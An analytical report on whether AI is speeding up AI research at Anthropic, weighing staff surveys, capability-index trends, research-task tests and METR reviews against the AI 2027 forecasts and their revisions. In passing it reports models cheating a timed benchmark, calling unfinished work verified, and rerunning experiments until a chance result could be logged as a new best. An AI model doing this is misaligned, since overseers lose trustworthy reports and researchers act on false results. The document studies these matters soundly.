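A doubling is much larger than the 1.25x speedup in overall AI progress that AI 2027 implies for early 2026, so a company could be exactly on the scenario's path and still report no doubling. But in April, Anthropic disclosed enough of its reasoning for outsiders to roughly estimate the speedup. If its staff judged their own productivity correctly, AI was making the company's progress about 1.3 times as fast, which corresponds to a progress multiplier of 1.5 to 1.6.

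### The test for a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes this as roughly two years of progress in one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring people or buying chips. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the early stages of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

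The threshold covers all AI progress. If algorithms account for half of that progress, doubling it requires a progress multiplier of 3, which AI 2027 assigns to Agent-2 in January 2027. If they account for two thirds, as Greenblatt assumes, the required multiplier is 2.5. Even if Anthropic meant only algorithmic research, the required multiplier would be 2, still well above 1.5.

In April, Anthropic estimated that the speedup was below 2x, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and thought it came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either.

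Anthropic sounded less sure in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling but mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration".

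Outsiders can't tell whether research sped up between June and August or whether Anthropic merely described it more cautiously, because the company does not publish the underlying figures. It has said its internal measures combine productivity estimates with indicators of how much of its research output depends on AI. It withholds most of these measures for competitive reasons and redacted many from the public version of the August report.

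### From productivity to progress

Kwa inferred a researcher uplift of 2.83x from Anthropic's code output. This is compatible with the company's finding, since Greenblatt's formula converts it to a speedup of only 1.77x when compute is fixed. By the same formula, a 2x speedup would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. In July 2026, Kwa thought Anthropic could reach that in the next year or so. He suspects that he and Anthropic don't disagree much and are estimating different quantities, but he can't check this because Anthropic's method is not public.

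The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile. Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of about 2.1x in algorithmic research, but Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than 2x. It explained that promising ideas need testing at large scale, which takes compute, and that it had combined the 4x with its best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output, which is the exponent in a formula like Greenblatt's. Anthropic did not publish the elasticity, but it estimated that doubling the speed of its overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported.

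That is enough to work backwards. Ten times 4x is 40x, so if the elasticity, e, is constant,

40^e = 2, which gives e = ln 2 / ln 40 = 0.19

An uplift of 4x then speeds up overall progress by 4^0.19 = 1.30x. If algorithms account for half of progress, the progress multiplier is 1.60, because (1.60 + 1) / 2 = 1.30. The elasticity might instead apply only to algorithmic research, with compute growth continuing as before. A 40x uplift would then have to produce a multiplier of 3, which implies an elasticity of 0.30 and a multiplier of 1.51 for a 4x uplift.

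Since "roughly ten times" is vague, the table also shows the results if Anthropic's true factor was five or twenty.

| Researcher uplift needed for a doubling | Speedup of all AI progress at 4x | Progress multiplier at 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 20x | 1.33x to 1.38x | 1.66 to 1.76 |
| 40x | 1.26x to 1.30x | 1.51 to 1.60 |
| 80x | 1.21x to 1.25x | 1.42 to 1.49 |

These figures are very close to AI 2027's assumptions of 1.5x for algorithmic research and 1.25x for all progress. They also suggest that Anthropic values extra labour less than Greenblatt does. Its elasticity of 0.30 for algorithmic research is at the bottom of the range he finds plausible, and close to the 0.33 implied by Ho and Whitfill's guess about laboratory budgets. Anthropic knows far more than they do about how its own research responds to more staff or chips, but its elasticity is still an estimate.

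The 4x is the weakest input. Redwood Research pointed out that it is unclear what Anthropic means by it. On one straightforward reading, the company would be just as well off without its AI tools if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. That would be a true researcher uplift of 4x, but staff may have been thinking only of their current tasks. METR also suspects that the answers were too high and told Anthropic so after assessing Mythos 5.1, but it did not make its own estimate. The earlier discount for misjudged speed reduces the 4x to 2.7x, which would make the multiplier 1.3 to 1.4.

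### Whether models are improving faster

Anthropic also checks whether model capabilities are improving at a faster rate. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, many of them private, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

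Anthropic looks for changes in the pace of progress by plotting its best models' scores against time, splitting the history at an earlier model, and fitting a straight line to each part. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that capabilities rose twice as fast after the split.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the split. Taken alone, this suggests that the pace of progress had at least roughly doubled. But the later line is fitted to very few models, and most benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely. Anthropic also found that the size of the bend depended heavily on which benchmarks were used.

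#### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made their advances without significant help from AI. It considers this its most direct evidence but can't publish the details because they would reveal the research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

The interviews may well explain a single large jump. They are less useful for detecting a multiplier of 1.5, which could come from thousands of experiments that each started a little sooner. People might not credit AI with any particular discovery, even if it made the discoveries arrive earlier.

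Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Because Anthropic checked only claims of large contributions, it was more likely to find exaggerated contributions than overlooked ones.

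Another reason for caution is that the jump reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, with help from weaker models. Any speedup from Mythos Preview itself would show only in later models.

Those models have not moved further above the old trend. In June, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9. In September, after recalculating the index with new data, it scored Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its old rate from a higher level. If each model were speeding up work on the next by more than the previous one had, later models should have moved further above the old trend.

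This is reasonable evidence against a strong feedback loop by September. But it covers only about five months, and research sped up by a new model still takes time to produce the next one.

#### What a multiplier of 1.5 would look like

The same scores provide a rough check on AI 2027's figure. Scores rose 2.4 points from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, a rate of 14 points a year. They rose another 2.5 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in a little under three months, a rate of about 11 points a year.

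If the index rises in proportion to AI progress, and would rise by 14 points a year without AI's help, a progress multiplier of 1.5 would raise this rate by a quarter, to 17.5 points, a difference of 3.5 points after a year. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a span of almost 11 points. Some of the error affects all the models alike, so the index measures differences between them more precisely than this span suggests. Even so, a speedup of that size could easily go undetected. A sustained doubling of the annual rate would add 14 points in a year and should be visible.

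A clear rise would not show that AI caused it. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If that rose to fourfold, the compute half of progress would be 26% faster on a logarithmic scale (ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26), and overall progress would be 13% faster. That is about half the effect of a 1.5 multiplier, without any help from AI. Hiring more researchers would also speed up algorithmic progress.

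AI help in the earlier years hides part of the effect. If AI tools already provided a multiplier of 1.1 while Anthropic was measuring its old trend, overall progress was 1.05 times as fast as it would have been without AI. A rise to 1.25 times the no-AI rate would then steepen the trend by only 19%.

Research may also be getting harder. In September, Anthropic called its use of AI a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress, but saw no clear sign of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of its old pace because the easier discoveries had already been made. An AI speedup of 1.25x would restore the old pace (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the slope ratio would be 1.

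Anthropic argues that if the index's trend doesn't steepen, one can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating progress. A steady trend can rule out acceleration compared with the past, but not a progress multiplier. The question in the August report, whether research is going twice as fast as it would without AI, is closer to the multiplier, but no benchmark trend can answer it.

### Tests on research tasks

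Scores on individual research tasks have risen much faster than any estimate of research speed. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model is given code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, achieved an average speedup of about 3x. Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026.

In June, Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used different processors, which affected the scores, and repeated the test on identical hardware.

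| Model | Average speedup of the training code, June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.95x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.45x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.75x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.81x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.64x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61x |

The repeat confirmed the roughly fifteenfold rise between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. But these figures measure how fast the finished code runs. They don't show how much time a researcher would save, let alone how much faster a laboratory would make discoveries. Anthropic equates a speedup of 4x with four to eight hours of human work, but gives no equivalent for 50x or 70x. A laboratory's engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for its largest models, which leaves less for AI to remove.

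The scores depend on persistence as well as ability. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. Mythos Preview sometimes cheated by moving the calculation outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the highest scores.

The training task was part of a set that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that failed these tasks could not speed up research much. Recent models pass almost all of them, so the set can no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic did not run the set for Mythos 5.1.

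#### Diagnosing real problems

Anthropic built a more realistic test, CoBench, from problems its engineers had solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the engineers solved the problem, and has to find the cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more.

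In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) gives scores from the August report, apparently on this test. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, despite scoring higher on the capability index. In a later run with more problems, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

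CoBench is closer to a laboratory's daily work than the training task is, but it includes only problems that someone had already noticed and solved. Research also involves deciding which problems to work on. A model that did all the diagnosis would free up engineers' time but might not improve the choice of experiments.

#### Engineering and judgement

An outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, found the same imbalance in April after giving Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those insights, test them and implement them. The model still failed to complete the task, partly because it ran out of time and partly because it judged its own ideas badly and drew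 overconfident conclusions. The tester also cautioned that the problem suited AI unusually well because it was clearly defined and gave fast feedback.

METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published METR's findings. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. On an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning, the model remained below expert level. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but that it probably sped up researchers noticeably, and by more than Mythos Preview did.

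Users of Mythos Preview at Anthropic describe similar limits. In a survey of 18 of them, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The weaknesses they reported included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, research taste and checking its own work.

In June, Anthropic used Claude to look for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it declared a software release healthy after looking for only one kind of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Mythos Preview once ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, until one measured better by chance, and it recorded that result as a new best.

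A researcher who acted on such a result could waste far more time than the model had saved her, so people have to keep checking the output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

These tests agree with what Anthropic's staff said in August 2025, that Claude helped less with design and planning than with other work. This supports the earlier conversions' assumption that the speedup comes mainly through coding. It also makes it hard to believe that AI had multiplied researchers' total useful output by four, unless faster coding had let them reorganise the rest of their work.

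### Whether the test would notice an acceleration in time

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models, up to Opus 4.6, posed little risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. METR also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. Anthropic had already analyzed acceleration separately in the April card, but that analysis still used the staff's estimate of 4x.

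Kwa worries that the 2x threshold is too insensitive. He thinks the researcher uplift needed to reach it basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding. Meanwhile, the company's compute keeps growing, and the threshold excludes its effect. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.52x, the combined effect on research would be

3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 5.1

so research could be about five times as fast just as Anthropic first detected a doubling due to AI. The calculation shows how much a threshold for AI's contribution alone can leave out. However, laboratories have been increasing their compute rapidly for years, and part of that growth may only offset the increasing difficulty of research. Kwa himself notes that in standard growth models, exponentially growing inputs are what it takes to sustain exponential progress. Five times the research effort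 therefore need not mean that models improve five times as fast.

Anthropic also concedes that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration. Published scores for released models may lag further behind the company's internal tools. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead on the capability index, but thezvi suspects the index understates the model's usefulness inside Anthropic, since Model 2 improved much more on the test of replacing researchers.

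A 2x speedup would not by itself mean that AI progress had entered a self-sustaining feedback loop. In such a loop, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next at least as quickly, even though the remaining discoveries are harder to find. Whether this happens also depends on how far AI labour can substitute for scarce compute, which is still unsettled. The trend since Mythos Preview shows no sign of such a loop, but it would look much the same if AI were providing a steady 1.25x speedup.

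Forecasters disagreed about much larger accelerations before any of these measurements existed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study from August 2025 with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records in other fields. They estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as equivalent to the extra chips it replaces. If a company doubles its compute and halves the compute its methods need, its effective compute quadruples.

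The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Neither group would have changed its view much if AI succeeded at research tasks lasting about a day, because many of the forecasters already expected AI to master such tasks by 2027.

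## How the authors of AI 2027 revised their speedup estimates

AI 2027's forecast date for the superhuman coder depended partly on how much AI would speed up research before then. Faster research produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research further. A higher estimate of the speedup from today's tools therefore moves all later milestones to earlier dates.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since changed the estimates and how they use them. During 2025 they lowered the early speedups and moved their forecast for full coding automation several years later. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier, and that November they concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by more than AI 2027 had assumed for that point.

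### The interpolation in the original model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion paper to AI 2027, estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate remained before the superhuman coder. It then converted this estimate into calendar time by assuming that progress would speed up along the way. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. For the superhuman coder, his median multiplier was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5. The model interpolated the speedups between these two stages.

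Let m₀ be the multiplier at the start, m₁ the superhuman coder's multiplier, and x the share of the distance covered so far. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to use

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^x

Their published code left out the subtraction and addition of 1:

m = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x

With a starting multiplier of 1.1 and a final one of 8.5, the intended formula gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gives 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted their median date by about nine months. The coded formula also allows the multiplier to fall below 1, which would mean that AI used to slow research down. This happens when the formula is extended backwards by only 5% of the distance to the superhuman coder.

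The table shows how long 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate would take under each formula if algorithms account for half of progress and compute keeps growing as before.

| Multiplier at the start | Intended formula | Formula as coded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 44 months | 32 months |
| 1.1 | 39 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 36 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 30 months | 28 months |

Raising the starting multiplier from 1.02 to 1.5 makes the superhuman coder arrive 14 months earlier under the intended formula. The starting value matters much less in the coded version, because the multiplier climbs quickly wherever it starts.

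The main criticism of this step is that it assumed large speedups from AI systems that were still far from automating coding. No data supported the shape of the curve, so the early date depended largely on an assumption about tools that did not exist yet. Fixing the bug only partly answers this criticism, because the intended formula is also a guess.

#### Harder discoveries

The April 2025 model also failed to account for how discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever.

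Suppose that each doubling of all the research ever done brings the same amount of progress, and that the total doubles every year without AI. If AI then permanently doubles the speed of research, the laboratory makes about 1.6 years' worth of progress in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.1 in the third. Under the April model, it would have made two years' worth every year. Progress stays well above its old rate only if AI keeps getting more useful.

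Lifland changed the model in May 2025 to account for this, crediting Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the revisions. The change delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by 13 months under the method that extrapolated the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The delay was 8 months under the method that started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added up the abilities AI would still lack after mastering it. With his other changes, the median date moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second.

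### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the April 2025 model did. With Lifland's median parameters and the faster of two assumptions about task length, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

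About two of those five years came from weaker speedups before the superhuman coder arrives. Part of this was due to the allowance for harder discoveries, and the rest to a lower estimate of how much intermediate AI systems would help. About half of the reduction in that estimate came from fixing the bug, and the other half from replacing the old model's more optimistic interpolation.

The remaining three years came in roughly equal parts from changes to other parameters (mainly those for task length), slower expected growth in compute and staff, and adding compute for experiments to the model. In the old model, labour was the only input to algorithmic research. Leaving out compute makes a given amount of AI labour look far more useful than it is, as the earlier conversions show.

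The AI Futures Project reported that it had revised its views more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. The three-to-five-year delay therefore mostly corrected the April 2025 reasoning, and would have been justified without any of the trials or surveys published that year.

It also overstates how much the forecasters changed their own estimates. Lifland had distrusted the old model's early dates, and in April 2025 his overall median for the superhuman coder was already 2030. In December, his overall median for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was mid-2032.

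Kokotajlo was uneasy about relying so much on task length, because nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation. He wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone had measured it well every six months, but nobody had.

### Grading the predictions

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked AI 2027's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 50% means a quantity moved half as far as predicted. The overall pace was about 65%, but the pace for research uplift was only about 17%.

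The overall figure combines very different quantities. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted. In mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, was 74.5%, compared with the 85% predicted in AI 2027. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but this gives compute a lot of weight because seven of the 15 predictions concerned it.

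The uplift prediction scored so badly mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

A lower baseline can produce a figure like 17% even when uplift is growing quickly. Suppose the story had research going 1.10 times as fast in spring 2025 and 1.30 times as fast by December, and that the true values were 1.03 and 1.13. The gain from AI would have more than quadrupled, while the story only had it tripling. Measured from the original 1.10, however, research would have covered just 0.03 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 15%. (These values are invented.)

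The low grade is therefore good evidence that AI helped less in 2025 than the scenario assumed, but poor evidence about how fast its help was growing. The baseline is also an estimate. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, did not measure staff at AI labs or research as a whole.

By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his earlier by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

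In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. The old and new estimates are not directly comparable because the update dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had fallen short of. Uplift still lagged the other measures, again partly because of the lowered baseline.

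### Extrapolating coding uplift

The same update also used coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. It assumes that the gain from AI grows exponentially. The gain is coding uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1x means no effect.

The method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling of the gain every five months, and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. The number of doublings required is

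log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = log₂ 19 = 4.25

At five months each, these doublings take about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.2x, the gain must double 6.57 times, which takes 33 months. If the uplift is 2x but the gain doubles every 3.5 months, full automation is 15 months away. The table gives other combinations.

| Coding uplift now | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
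|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

If the present gain were half as large, reaching the threshold would take only one more doubling. Changing the threshold within the range the forecasters considered has even less effect. Their full model used a threshold of 32x, which would add about three and a half months to the 21 months. Kokotajlo chose a lower value because a company could also use AI on coding tasks that it does inefficiently.

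In the fuller model, the gain doubles faster as automation approaches, and automation itself changes the growth of AI capability. The simple model ignores these effects. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, task length and revenue gave him nearly the same date. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple model's output before setting his. They acknowledge that their choices may have favoured what they already believed.

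An automated coder would not by itself produce the large research speedups in AI 2027. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, Greenblatt's formula gives a progress multiplier of 1.4 to 2.3 for a 20x coding uplift. AI 2027 assumes a multiplier of 4 when coding is fully automated.

#### Where the 2x came from

Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the smaller speedup in METR's late-2025 trial, as something like a lower bound. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 was the high end of the range. He also drew on Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that the labour uplift in AI research was 1.7x.

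Greenblatt's figure covers all of the labour, so Kokotajlo expected the uplift for coding alone to be higher. If AI helped only with coding, and coding used to take half of the time, the coding uplift would have to be 2.9x to match Greenblatt's figure under a Cobb-Douglas model. Starting from 2.9x, the automated coder would arrive in about 17 months instead of 21.

The 1.7x estimate implies a modest research speedup. Greenblatt's own formula converts it to a progress multiplier of 1.34, and his weights for algorithms and compute then give a 1.23x speedup for AI progress as a whole. Both are below AI 2027's figures for early 2026 (1.5 and 1.25x), even though the estimate dates from later that year. The estimate is private, so outsiders cannot check what he based it on.

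### Does a constant bias leave the trend intact?

The doubling time came largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x about seven months later. The reported gain over 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling every two months. But the 4x came with Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend in capabilities. Dating the model to when the trend would have reached its level lengthens the period to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

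In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI increases their productivity. They argued that the trend would still hold unless this bias had grown a lot. Whether that is correct depends on which quantity the bias multiplies.

Suppose that people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, b:

reported uplift − 1 = b × (true uplift − 1)

If b is 3, true uplift rose from 1.08x to 2x. The gain above 1x still grew twelvefold, so the doubling time is unchanged and the argument holds.

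Now suppose that people exaggerate uplift itself:

reported uplift = b × true uplift

With a b of 1.5, roughly the factor by which developers overestimated their speed in METR's first trial, true uplift rose from 0.83x to 2.67x. The first gain is negative and the last is positive, so the growth has no doubling time. The same is true for any b of 1.25 or more. A smaller bias makes the trend look steeper than it would with no bias. If b is 1.1, the gain grew 19-fold, which is a doubling every 1.6 months before the adjustment for Mythos Preview.

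METR's trial does not fit the version that preserves the trend. The developers reported a positive gain when the measured gain was negative, and no positive value of b relates the two. This does not prove that people exaggerate uplift itself by a constant factor, but it leaves little reason to assume that their bias takes the one form that preserves the doubling time.

One could extrapolate uplift without subtracting 1, since multiplying uplift by a constant would not change its 3.2-fold rise. Over the stretched year, that rise is a doubling every seven and a half months, so going from 2x to 20x would take about 25 months. Subtracting 1 gives 15 months from the same two surveys.

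The bias may also have changed, since the second survey covered far more staff than the first. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is what would result if staff had exaggerated the gain about twice as much in the second survey as in the first. However, he lengthened the doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought that uplift was growing more slowly, and did not derive it from a change in bias.

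### The November 2026 revision

New evidence superseded the August forecast less than three months later. METR had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, compute figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

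Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

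This differs from Anthropic's system cards up to September, which described Mythos Preview as a single jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. The main new information was about unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the single jump is still defensible based on public models alone, but not once internal models are included.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Taking 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x also gives about 1.7x. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

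This 1.7x is a much larger claim than Greenblatt's 1.7x, which referred to labour alone. If algorithms account for half of progress, it implies a progress multiplier of 2.4 and, by Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 4.9x. If they account for two thirds, the multiplier is about 2.1 and the labour uplift 3.7x. As thezvi points out, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

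Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7x speedup five months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. The averaging used earlier in this reference gives a smaller lead. AI 2027 reaches a multiplier of 2.4 in January 2027, two or three months after METR's visit ended. That multiplier is between the 2x of the latest Agent-1 and the 3x of Agent-2.

#### New dates

All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone after the superhuman coder, in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

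They used several methods, and the dates vary a good deal.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| December 2025 model, restricted to runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste continues to improve at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
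| Self-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. The method closest to August's, extrapolating self-reported uplift, gives the latest date. The earliest date becomes later if the model must also match a speedup of only 1.2x in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than is typical of runs that match only the November figure. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

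Responding to METR's findings in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

#### How firm is the 1.7x?

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to Infobae, METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, and without that figure the 1.9x could not be converted into a speedup from AI. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check.

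Staff were even more enthusiastic than in the spring. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, overall progress could be speeding up much less. Under the elasticity inferred earlier from Anthropic's April statement, a 12x productivity gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.6x.

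On the other hand, the 1.7x would be too low if research has been getting harder.

### A late scenario or a bad starting point

Critics can argue that AI 2027 did well on the measures that matter least to its central claim. Revenue and data centre construction can stay on schedule even if AI does not improve itself. The story's later events depend on how much AI speeds up research, which the forecasters themselves graded as by far the furthest behind schedule. They also had to remove about two years' worth of early speedup from their model. Much of that speedup had come from a coding error and an assumption that discoveries would not get harder.

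Data on real work support this case. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In a central path from the original timelines model, AI can complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between such forecasts and real work is growing because benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google, with little or none from Anthropic.

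OpenAI's researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with 60% of its people and the agents does as well as the full team without them, having the agents is equivalent to having 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many people. When a separate question asked about compute, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute. Greenblatt's formula converts these answers to progress multipliers of about 1.3 for headcount and 1.2 for compute, both well below what METR's findings imply for Anthropic. The trades were hypothetical, and people may hesitate to give up their colleagues.

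The best counterargument is that the forecasters misjudged the initial uplift more than its growth rate. In an exponential trend, starting with half the assumed gain causes a delay of only one doubling, or five months at Kokotajlo's rate. Actual uplift can therefore be well below a scenario's for a year and then catch up quickly. The two speedups that the November update tried to match, 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, may show this pattern. If algorithms account for half of progress, these speedups correspond to multipliers of 1.4 and 2.4, which would put research at Anthropic slightly behind the scenario in spring and ahead of it by autumn.

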